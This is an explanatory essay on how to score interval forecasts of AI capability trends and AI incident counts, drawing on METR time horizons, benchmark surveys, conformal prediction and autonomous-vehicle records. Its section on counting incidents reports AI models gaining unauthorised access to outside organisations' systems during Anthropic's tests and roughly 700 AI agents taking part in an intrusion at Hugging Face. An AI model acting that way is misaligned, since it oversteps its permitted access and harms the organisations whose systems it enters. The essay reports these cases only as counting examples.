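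In the table in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes. Suppose two forecasters had to predict the horizon of the best model in late November 2025, 273 days later. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d days, then after t days it is

H₀ × 2^(t/d).

METR's original report of March 2025 found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. The formula gives about 150 minutes with d = 207 days and about 500 minutes with d = 89 days. The slow-trend forecaster gives a 90% interval of 110 to 210 minutes, and the fast-trend forecaster gives 250 to 900. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, and METR measured its horizon at 320 minutes.

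| Interval (minutes) | Winkler score | Score on the log scale |
|---|---|---|
| 110 to 210 | 100 + 20 × 110 = 2,300 | 0.65 + 20 × 0.42 = 9.07 |
| 250 to 900 | 650 | 1.28 |

The fast-trend forecaster scores better on both scales, by a larger ratio on the log scale. His interval is 6.5 times as wide as hers in minutes, but only about twice as wide in logarithms. The log scale seems the better choice because the forecasters disagree about a rate of growth.

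This result depends on a single outcome. If the horizon had been 150 minutes, the slow-trend forecaster would have scored 100 and her rival 2,650. The slow-trend forecaster would have won with any outcome below about 244 minutes. METR's 95% range for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, which extends below that threshold, so there is some doubt about which forecaster should have won.

The fast-trend forecaster also has an unfair advantage, because nobody had the 89-day figure in February 2025. METR fitted it in January 2026 to models released since 2024, including Opus 4.5 itself. A real forecaster would have had to choose which period to extrapolate from. In the January data, the doubling time is 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These doubling times imply about 160, 250 and 500 minutes for November 2025.

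Some early evidence suggested a faster trend. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, METR's original report mentioned a possible doubling every three to five months in 2024, based on only six data points. That pace would have implied a time horizon of about 210 to 480 minutes. The measured horizon of 320 minutes corresponds to a doubling every 113 days.

### How much weight to give a faster trend

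A forecaster who had read that report could honestly have given both trends some probability. Suppose she treats each trend's interval as the central 90% interval of a log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed). The table shows her best interval for several probabilities of the fast trend, with its score for an outcome of 320.

| Probability of the fast trend | Honest 90% interval | Score |
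|---|---|---|
| 0% | 110 to 210 | 2,300 |
| 5% | 111 to 260 | 1,350 |
| 10% | 111 to 474 | 363 |
| 20% | 112 to 617 | 505 |

The upper end of her interval rises steeply as the chance she gives to a shift increases from 5% to 10%. A 90% interval leaves 5% of the probability above it, so at 5% nearly the whole fast-trend distribution can lie above the upper end, but at 10% half of it has to fall inside the interval. Two forecasters who differ only slightly about the chance of a shift can therefore give very different intervals.

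A forecaster who honestly gave the fast trend a 5% chance would have scored poorly in November 2025. Her forecast would still have been the best one to report given her beliefs, and a grader would need many such cases to find out whether trends steepen more often than she thinks.

Intervals based on a fitted trend usually leave out the chance that next year's models will follow a different trend. Statisticians often produce these intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the existing data and refitting the line to each. The spread of the fitted lines shows only how precisely the past data determine the trend.

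### Two sets of forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress over the following year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, helped analyse the 421 responses. Most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, and most were early in their careers. Half of all participants expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

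In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made statistical forecasts for some of the same benchmarks. They first compared six methods on 38 existing language models, fitting each method to earlier models and predicting later ones. They then chose a method that extrapolates the rating users give to leading models in blind comparisons and converts the predicted rating into a benchmark score. They used it to forecast January 2026 results for simple agents and for agents whose developers had worked hard to raise the score.

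The table compares the survey's medians and the Pimpale team's forecasts with what Epoch AI recorded at the end of 2025. RE-Bench consists of machine-learning engineering problems, and a score of 1 matches a human expert. SWE-bench Verified tests fixing real software bugs, Cybench uses cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld covers simple computer tasks.

| Quantity | Survey median | Pimpale and colleagues | Outcome |
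|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 66% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | none | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | none | $30.4 billion |

The two groups made similar errors, expecting too much progress in software repair (SWE-bench Verified) and too little in cybersecurity (Cybench). The survey did much better on RE-Bench, but the comparison is unequal because the statistical forecast assumed unoptimised agents. The RE-Bench outcome of 1.13 also comes from only five of the seven tasks.

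The survey participants' largest error was on revenue. Many wrote that they had extrapolated from revenue growing two- to threefold a year. Epoch AI points out that the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. So even people who expected unusually fast AI progress underestimated the change in this trend.

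Graders can't compute an interval score for the survey medians because each median is a single point. They can compute only its absolute error, which is $14.4 billion for revenue. Suppose two participants both gave a median of $16 billion, but one had a 90% interval of $12 billion to $22 billion and the other had a 90% interval of $8 billion to $40 billion. With an outcome of $30.4 billion, the first interval would score 178 and the second 32, although both medians would have the same error. The spread of the 421 answers can't replace the missing intervals, because it measures how much participants disagreed, and they can agree closely while each is very unsure.

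The survey asked for probabilities that OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were would rise. The median participant gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose (the organisers annulled a fourth question). The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, but three questions are far too few to show a lack of skill.

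### Intervals for dates

Pimpale and colleagues also gave 95% intervals for when agents would reach certain scores. They expected an RE-Bench score of 1 around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents had passed that score by the end of 2025, about a year ahead of the central forecast.

If the crossing happened in August 2025 or later, it fell within the interval, and the Winkler score is the interval's width, 93 months. If it had happened two months before August, the score would have been 93 + 40 × 2 = 173. Almost all the width allowed for delay, as it did for their other benchmarks, but the crossing came near the early end.

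Well-optimised agents were expected to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with an interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They were expected to reach the same level on Cybench in December 2026, with an interval from April 2026 to April 2029. These intervals, at 23 and 36 months, are much narrower because far more data were available on well-optimised agents.

The paper warned that its forecasts might be too low. Most of its data came from models whose progress depended on larger initial training runs, but OpenAI's o1 had recently shown that models could also improve by reasoning for longer before they answer. The paper's tests on past data could not show whether the forecasts were too low, since some covered only two months. In those tests, the chosen method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points. Its forecasts a year ahead were off by 6 points on SWE-bench Verified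 and 16 on Cybench. Two benchmarks are too few to establish that the method got worse, but the short tests were not good evidence about forecasts for a whole year.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon METR would record by the end of the year. An 80% horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, so it is shorter than the 50% horizon. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 3 for the public.

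The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The experts' median of 3.4 hours by the end of December implied a doubling about every seven months, which would be a return to METR's original trend. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a value of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That value already exceeded the public's median for the end of the year and was less than half an hour below the medians of the other two groups. Because these figures are only medians, a grader cannot tell whether the panellists had allowed for such a jump.

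Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took third place in the AI Digest survey, predicted in January 2026 on her blog Planned Obsolescence that METR's longest 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th percentile about 40, which gives a central 60% interval. For this interval α = 0.4, so each hour by which the outcome falls outside it adds 5 points to the score. An outcome of 30 hours would score 25, the width of the interval, and an outcome of 100 hours would score 25 + 5 × 60 = 325.

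She changed her mind within weeks. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) gives her new guess of over 100 hours by the end of the year, on the same kind of task. Even if she is right this time, one outcome above a 60% interval is weak evidence against the forecaster, because she expected that to happen one time in five. She also gave a 60% interval of $60 billion to $300 billion for the annualised revenue of the same three companies in December 2026. That interval allows for growth of between two and ten times, a much wider range than most survey participants seem to have considered a year earlier.

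Forecasters often can't tell at the time whether a trend has changed. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, so the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Later evidence from inside one company points to a real change. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. No one can score that interval, because it estimates an underlying rate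 that can't be observed directly. METR also said that the index may exaggerate real improvement, and Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

Question writers also have to specify which trend they mean. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from OpenAI and Google show AI systems completing much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. He finds that the length of the tasks OpenAI's systems could complete in its own work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolating that chart would predict. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), bases the conclusion in its title on tests of public models. Both findings can be correct, because a system may improve quickly on tasks that a program can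 mark and slowly on work that depends on colleagues and unclear goals.

### COVID-19 as a larger record

The COVID-19 forecast hubs hold the largest record of interval forecasts made while trends were changing. Teams usually forecast one to four weeks ahead, so a team that covered every state and territory sent the American hub over 200 forecasts a week. New variants, lockdowns and vaccines repeatedly turned growth into decline and back.

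Cramer, Ray and colleagues evaluated the hub's forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Among 27 models that had submitted regularly, about a third did no better than a simple baseline that carried the latest weekly figure forward. Individual models' accuracy varied a great deal over time, and a combination of all the teams' forecasts was the most consistently accurate. These results support the view that a model's good record in one wave is a poor guide to its accuracy in the next.

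Even this record contains less information about changing trends than its size suggests. A new variant raises deaths in many states at once, so forecasts for different places tend to fail at the same time, and the number of turning points matters more than the number of intervals. But the hubs observed several turning points in each country within two years, and every outcome was known within weeks.

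### Intervals from language models

People increasingly ask language models for forecasts, but the models' intervals are usually too narrow. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of the year's silver shortage. The models could search about 320,000 news articles, and the background articles dated from before September 2025.

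None of the models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%. With 1,000 independent questions, chance would shift these figures by only one or two points. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, so these results may not hold for later models.

The models did worst on large numbers. Most covered over 80% of outcomes between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000. Coverage also fell from about 86% when a model searched once to 65% when it searched five times, probably because models search more when a question is hard.

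Qin and Andriushchenko scored the intervals with the Winkler score on the log scale. GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a clearly better score. In a separate comparison of reasoning settings, GPT-5.1 did best at the medium setting, with an average of 6.97. An interval that contained the outcome would get that score only if its upper end were about 1,060 times its lower end. A minority of very large misses probably accounts for much of the average.

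Coverage can fall short even without distribution shift. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found an even larger shortfall on questions that don't involve the future. Their benchmark, FermiEval, asks for the order of magnitude of quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. They tested small, cheap models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now well behind the leading ones. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o-mini's coverage hardly changed with the level requested: 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

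The Forecasting Research Institute has since found that several AI systems match superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. But it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and the comparison in its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026 and to add questions about quantiles, which would test interval forecasts directly.

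### Conformal adjustment

If a forecaster's intervals have been too narrow in the past, a grader or user can widen the next one by an amount based on past misses. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that do this with a guarantee of coverage. Epstein and colleagues used a version called split conformal calibration:

1. Collect n past intervals [Lᵢ, Uᵢ] and their outcomes yᵢ.
2. For each, compute sᵢ = max(Lᵢ − yᵢ, yᵢ − Uᵢ). This is the distance by which the outcome missed the interval, and it is negative if the outcome was inside.
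3. Sort these values from lowest to highest and take the one in position k, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Call it q.
4. Replace the next interval [L, U] with [L − q, U + q].

With 19 past forecasts and a nominal level of 90%, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so q is the second-largest value. If q is 12, an interval of 40 to 60 becomes 28 to 72. If the old intervals were too wide, q is negative and the new interval is narrower.

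The guarantee assumes that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of the same cases is equally likely. The new value of s is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list. The chance that it lies in one of the lowest k positions is at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Whenever it does, the new interval contains the outcome. This argument needs no assumption about how the forecaster chose the original intervals.

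Epstein and colleagues calculated the adjustment from 500 FermiEval questions and tested it on another 500. Coverage rose almost exactly to the nominal level for all the models. At the 99% level, the average Winkler score fell from 293 to 119, although the new intervals were wider. Both sets of questions came from the same collection, so exchangeability was a reasonable assumption.

A change of trend breaks that assumption, because the newest case is more likely than the others to produce a large miss. Suppose the slow-trend forecaster had nine earlier intervals for METR's horizon, and her worst miss was an outcome 10% above the upper end. If she applies the method on the log scale, she divides the lower end of her new interval by 1.1 and multiplies the upper end by 1.1, which widens it from 110 to 210 minutes to 100 to 231 minutes. The wider interval still misses the outcome of 320 minutes,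 because the adjustment is based on misses under the old trend, and her score improves only from 2,300 to 1,911.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that keeps adjusting as the data change. Adaptive conformal inference replaces the fixed α in the calculation with a working value αₜ, and updates it after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − mₜ).

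Here mₜ is 1 if the interval at time t missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it, and γ is a step size that the user chooses. A miss lowers αₜ, which tends to widen the next interval, while a hit raises αₜ slightly, which tends to narrow it. For a 90% target with γ = 0.05, one miss lowers αₜ from 0.10 to 0.055. Each hit then adds 0.005, so it takes nine hits to return to 0.10.

This rule controls the long-run share of misses without any assumption about exchangeability. Adding up the updates for T outcomes and rearranging gives

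(share of misses) − α = (α₁ − α_(T+1)) / (γT).

The working value can't drift far below zero. Once it reaches zero or less, the method gives the whole number line, which cannot miss, so the next update raises it again. It therefore never falls below −γ. If it starts at α, the share of misses can exceed α by at most

(α + γ) / (γT).

The bound holds even if the trend changes many times. But it concerns only coverage, and the method can satisfy it by giving infinite intervals, as an established method of this kind did for American Express shares. The method also cannot prevent the first miss after a change. In the METR example, the update would have widened the next forecast after November 2025, but the grader would already have recorded the bad score.

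### Why yearly outcomes are too few

Many questions about AI capability, including those from the AI Digest survey and the Forecasting Research Institute, ask for a value at the end of the year. A single series of such questions produces one outcome a year. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, the bound on excess misses is 3/T, so guaranteeing that a 90% interval misses no more than 15% of the time would take 60 outcomes. A weekly epidemic forecast would produce that many in about 14 months, while a yearly capability forecast would take 60 years.

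The underlying conformal calculation also needs at least 1/α − 1 past outcomes to give a finite interval, which is 9 for a 90% interval, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%. With fewer, k is larger than n, so the sorted list has no value in position k and the interval has to be infinite. For a 90% interval with exactly nine past outcomes, q is the largest of the nine values.

Suppose a forecaster collects nine yearly outcomes, makes her first conformal interval in year 10 and misses. With γ = 0.05, the working value drops to 0.055. A finite interval now requires 18 past outcomes, but she has only ten, so her intervals are infinite from year 11 to year 14. They become finite again in year 15, when she has 14 outcomes and the working value has risen to 0.075.

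A larger step size makes the method react faster but doesn't solve the problem. With γ = 0.5, the guarantee of no more than 15% misses holds after 24 outcomes instead of 60. But one miss lowers the working value from 0.10 to −0.35, and each later hit raises it by only 0.05. The forecaster would have to give the whole number line as the interval for at least eight years after every miss.

Organisers could get outcomes faster by asking about every new leading model. METR's January 2026 data include 11 models that set a record when they appeared, just above the minimum of nine needed for a 90% interval. But those models span the period in which the trend seems to have changed, so they are unlikely to be exchangeable.

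Organisers could also ask about many benchmarks each year, as the survey did. Pimpale and colleagues cite a finding that one common factor explains around 80% of the variation in benchmark scores between models. If forecast errors had a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of benchmarks would provide only as much information as 1.25 independent outcomes. The errors for 2025 were probably less closely related, since forecasters overestimated SWE-bench Verified and underestimated Cybench in the same year. Pooling benchmarks should help somewhat, but a general acceleration in AI would still move most scores in the same direction. For yearly forecasts, forecasters have to use their own judgement to include the chance of a new trend in their intervals, because the record of misses is too short to estimate it.

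## Forecasts of AI incident rates

Databases of AI incidents grow every month, so people who forecast incident counts do not have to wait a year for each outcome. But it is hard to know what the counts measure. The AI Incident Database's annual count rose by 55% between 2024 and 2025, which may be because AI systems became more dangerous, people used them more, or journalists covered a larger share of the harm.

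The expected count μ is the product of these three influences:

μ = E × r × p.

Here E is exposure (the amount of use over which incidents can occur, such as miles driven), r is the number of incidents per unit of use, and p is the chance that an incident is recorded. The 55% rise in recorded incidents between 2024 and 2025 is consistent with use tripling while p stayed the same and r fell by nearly half (1.55/3 ≈ 0.52). It is also consistent with E and r staying the same while p rose by 55%.

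An interval forecast of "incidents next year" is a forecast of the recorded count, which depends on exposure, risk and reporting. The forecaster who gave 350 to 700 incidents for 2027 allowed for a factor of 1.41 on either side of 495. If she is equally unsure about all three, and her errors about them are independent, her interval allows for an error of only about 22% in each.

A forecaster can score well on the number of incidents without understanding the risk. Suppose she expects use to double and the risk per use to stay the same, but instead use stays the same and the risk per use doubles. Her interval scores just as well because the expected number of incidents is the same, although a regulator would respond very differently to the two cases.

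### Harm that grows more slowly than use

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, tried to separate harm from exposure for chatbots. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when Americans sought support. No count of these conversations exists, so they estimated it from the number of weekly users and OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. They then applied OpenAI's figures on how often its models respond badly.

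Relevant conversations rose from an estimated 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and bad responses rose from an estimated 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of bad responses therefore grew by about 70%, while their share of conversations fell from 60% to 33%. Forecasts of more harm and of safer chatbots would both have been right.

These estimates apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot, including companion apps, which behave quite differently and are popular with teenagers. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates, Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 59% probability that use had risen while harm per use had fallen.

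### Autonomous vehicles in two records

Autonomous vehicles provide a better test because California requires companies testing them on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these mandatory reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies mainly on news coverage. The paper applies methods that health agencies use to track a disease when doctors report only some cases, and report them late.

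They found 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents in the database from July 2014 to February 2025, described in 565 news reports. Of the 128 months, 57% had no incident. From January 2019 onwards, they could compare the database with collision reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The database had between 0 and 4 incidents a month, and the DMV received between 0 and 22 reports.

The monthly counts had a correlation of only 0.123, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none. Late news coverage doesn't explain the weak correlation, because when Abraham and colleagues shifted one series against the other by up to six months, the correlation never exceeded 0.199 and was never statistically significant.

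In October 2023 the two records even moved in opposite directions. A car operated by the robotaxi company Cruise struck and dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended operations. Cruise's collisions in the DMV record fell from 6–8 a month to almost none, but incidents in the news-based record increased because the crash attracted so much coverage.

Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion" or "rare and mitigated", using the same rules for the news reports and the mandatory data. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The researchers concluded that experts who know where companies operate should interpret the counts. To demonstrate this, they identified the main changes in California's robotaxi business from news reports alone. This is weak evidence because they had already seen the mandatory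 data, and a fair test would use experts who hadn't seen it.

From December 2020 to November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly number of incidents was roughly flat and the rate per mile fell, but the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The rate of 1.67 is probably too high for California, because some of the 39 incidents happened elsewhere.

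### A forecast that allows negative incidents

Abraham and colleagues also forecast the news-based count for the twelve months from March 2025. Their ARIMA model, a standard model for time series, predicted 0.8 incidents in each month, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 2.5. The interval includes negative values because the model assumes normally distributed errors, so it extends equally far above and below the prediction. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend a model designed for counts.

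The Poisson distribution is the obvious candidate. The historical counts had a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, close to the equality that a Poisson distribution requires. With a mean of 0.8, it gives these probabilities:

| Incidents in the month | Probability | Probability of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.9% | 44.9% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 80.9% |
| 2 | 14.4% | 95.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 99.1% |
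| 4 | 0.8% | 99.9% |

The central 90% interval is [0, 2], and the central 95% interval is [0, 3]. If the Poisson model is right, the 95% interval has an expected Winkler score of 3.4, compared with 4.8 for the ARIMA interval from −0.9 to 2.5. Most of the difference comes from the 0.9 points of the ARIMA interval's width that cover negative values, which are impossible.

Abraham and colleagues also fitted a negative binomial distribution, which allows the variance to exceed the mean. It fitted the past data almost exactly as well as the Poisson. But with a mean of 0.8 and their dispersion setting, its 90% interval is [0, 3], so 128 months of data are not enough to determine even the upper end of a very short interval.

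The interval also depends on mileage. At 1.67 incidents per million miles, the expected count is 0.8 in an average month of 0.49 million miles. In the busiest month, August 2023, the cars drove 1.05 million miles, which raises the expected count to 1.75 and gives a 90% Poisson interval of [0, 4]. A forecaster would have to double the upper end for that month even if the cars were exactly as safe as before.

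### How the choice of record changes the grade

Suppose a forecaster gives the interval [0, 2] for the number of autonomous-vehicle incidents next month, and the question doesn't say which record will be used to count them. If the organiser uses the news-based database and finds 2 incidents, her score is 2, the width of her interval. If he uses the mandatory record and finds 22 collisions, her score is 2 + 20 × 20 = 402.

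A rival forecaster assumes that the organiser will use the mandatory record, which contained 793 collision reports when Abraham and colleagues analysed it, or roughly ten a month. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 10 gives a 90% interval of [5, 15].

| Interval | 2 incidents in the news-based record | 22 reports in the mandatory record |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 2 | 402 |
| [5, 15] | 70 | 150 |

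Each forecaster wins on the record that he or she had in mind, so the comparison says nothing about who understood the risk better.

The rival's interval is also too narrow for his own collision record. If the monthly mean were constant at 10, the chance of 22 or more collisions in a given month would be about 0.07%. But the mean changed from month to month as fleets grew and companies suspended operations. The Poisson distribution suits the news-based record partly because that record has so few incidents that such changes are hardly noticeable.

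### Reporting delay

Autonomous vehicle incidents were reported after an average delay of 170 days. Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal curve to the delays, and the fitted curve has a median of about 17 days. On that curve, about 12% of reports take more than a year.

If the curve also holds for the first report of each incident, a count made the day after a quarter ends will include only about 60% of the quarter's incidents that eventually become public. Suppose the eventual count has a Poisson distribution with a mean of 10, which gives a 90% interval of [5, 15]. The count made the day after the quarter ends then has a mean of 6 and a 90% interval of [2, 10], so the correct interval depends on the cut-off date.

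Health agencies correct for reporting delays by nowcasting, or estimating the current number of cases from incomplete reports. The simplest method divides the number of cases reported so far by the share usually reported by that point. If 6 incidents have been reported and the usual share is 60%, the estimate is 10. This method requires delays to stay stable. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues found that reports often took several years before 2019, but that the median delay since 2021 was one day.

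A count of security incidents can miss those that nobody has discovered yet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. The earliest dated from April, but Anthropic began searching its records only on 23 July. It identified all three the next day and published them on 30 July. A count of second-quarter incidents taken on 1 July would therefore have missed at least one.

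Without that search, these incidents might never have become public, because the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by then had not noticed anything. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had disclosed a similar case on 21 July. When one disclosure prompts others, reports arrive in clusters, and monthly counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, even if the incidents were independent.

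A later count of the second quarter may not include these three incidents either. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists one of them under 30 July, the day it was announced, because its editors did not know when it happened. That date puts it in the third quarter. The database calculates reporting lag as the time from the incident date to the first published report, so the recorded lag for this incident is zero. The database's published lags are therefore likely to be too short.

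The incident that prompted Anthropic's search became public much faster. The AI Incident Database dates the intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published a statement identifying its own models as the source. The case could have been counted in a question about AI incidents in general five days after it began, but in a question about OpenAI's models only after ten days.

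Editors can also add older incidents in clusters. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) describes the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database gained from May to July 2026, including one about a wrongful arrest in June 2021. At least 15 of the entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton, who edits the database, noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local press. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. Anyone forecasting new entries for those months would have had to predict what an editor would choose to research.

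### What counts as one incident

The Hugging Face intrusion has a single entry in the AI Incident Database, although METR found in August 2026 that about 700 agents had taken part. If a forecaster had given [0, 2] for the number of such attacks that month and this had been the only one, her score would have been 2. If the organiser had counted each agent's participation separately, her score would have been 2 + 20 × 698 = 13,962.

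Counting a coordinated attack by many agents as one incident seems right if the question is how often such attacks happen, because the agents' actions were not independent. But this treats an attack by 700 agents the same as an attack by one. An organiser who cares about scale could ask forecasters for the number of attacks and, separately, for the number of agents or victims in the largest attack.

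The incidents Anthropic disclosed are harder to count. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found unauthorised access in six, four of which affected the same organisation. The AI Incident Database has three entries for this, one per incident. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects incidents from news stories, has at least two. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) is dated 30 July and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but both entries describe the same three intrusions. A count of the monitor's September entries would therefore include events that had ended by July.

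With the number of runs as the exposure, the rate is about 4 affected runs or 2 incidents per 100,000 runs. Whether a forecaster counts affected runs or incidents also affects how wide her interval should be. Suppose the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution, and future incidents resemble these three, which affected four, one and one runs. The variance of the number of affected runs is then three times its mean, so using a Poisson distribution for affected runs would make her interval too narrow.

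Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm shows how far the choice of unit can change an apparent trend.

| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Instances of harm those entries describe | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | at least 5,000 times |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | about 10 times |
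| Individual cases left in the OECD monitor after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated bad responses by chatbots | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |

The growth in the second row comes mainly from two entries that each describe a widespread pattern rather than a single event. The fourth row excludes those entries and any duplicates. A forecaster could predict any one of these numbers well and still be badly wrong about the others.

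### Writing a question that can be scored

An organiser has to make four choices before forecasters can give comparable intervals. Mengesha and colleagues offer a template that settles some of them: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" S is who or what is at risk, O is what exposes them to harm, R is the event to count, and T is the period. For autonomous vehicles, the question might be "Among cars tested on California's public roads that drive in autonomous mode, how many collisions will there be in 2027?"

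Organisers still need a source to resolve the question. The DMV's collision reports work well because the law defines what companies must report, but few other kinds of AI incident have such a record. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents but does not require authorities to publish them, and the laws in California and New York cover only the most severe cases at a few developers. For most incidents, organisers therefore depend on the news. Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only a subset of incidents and that not all of those reach the database. If a new law or a surge of media interest changes the share of incidents recorded, it causes a distribution shift in the record even if the risk stays the same.

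The choice of exposure depends on what the forecast is for. An agency that investigates collisions needs the total, so a plain count is best. A regulator who wants to know whether the cars are becoming safer should ask for collisions per million autonomous miles, which can be scored directly because companies report both numbers. Organisers can also ask for separate intervals for collisions and miles, to see which a forecaster misjudged.

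When nobody records how much an AI tool is used, a substitute measure may reflect something other than use. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues counted GitHub bookmarks of eight face-swapping programs, giving older bookmarks less weight. After adjusting for these and for Google searches, they found that the risk had shifted upwards in March 2022, about a year before the raw incident counts surged. But a bookmark doesn't show that anyone made a deepfake, so a forecast of incidents per bookmark would partly be a forecast of the programs' popularity.

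The organiser needs a rule for counting borderline cases. For collisions, she might count each crash once, however many autonomous cars were involved. For attacks by AI agents, she might count each affected organisation once and merge entries that describe the same events. She should also say whether a report about a general pattern counts, and whether a car with a supervising driver is autonomous. Abraham and colleagues left out Tesla's driver-assistance incidents when they interpreted the database because those cars have a supervising driver.

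The cut-off needs two dates, one for the end of the period in which incidents must happen and one for reading the record. The organiser must also say how incidents with unknown dates will be treated. Based on the delay curve for autonomous vehicles, a news-based count for 2027 would include about 77% of the eventual total if read on 1 January 2028. Waiting until 1 July would raise this to about 88% but delay the score.

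## Outcomes that are only partly observed

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart of time horizons and put the model's 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours". The same day, METR posted a notice that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. A forecaster who had given an interval of 10 to 40 hours could not compute her Winkler score, because the horizon might have been 20 hours or 200 hours.

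An outcome is right-censored if the record shows only that it is at least some value. Other defects in a record need different treatment:

- A missing outcome has no recorded value. In early September 2026, METR's chart had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.
- A revised outcome has a recorded value that later changed. Epoch AI first gave the best OSWorld score of 2025 as 66.3%, and later as 72.6%.
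- A disputed outcome has several possible values, and the choice between them depends on a rule that the question left out.

An incident count taken before the late reports arrive is also right-censored, since those reports can normally only raise it.

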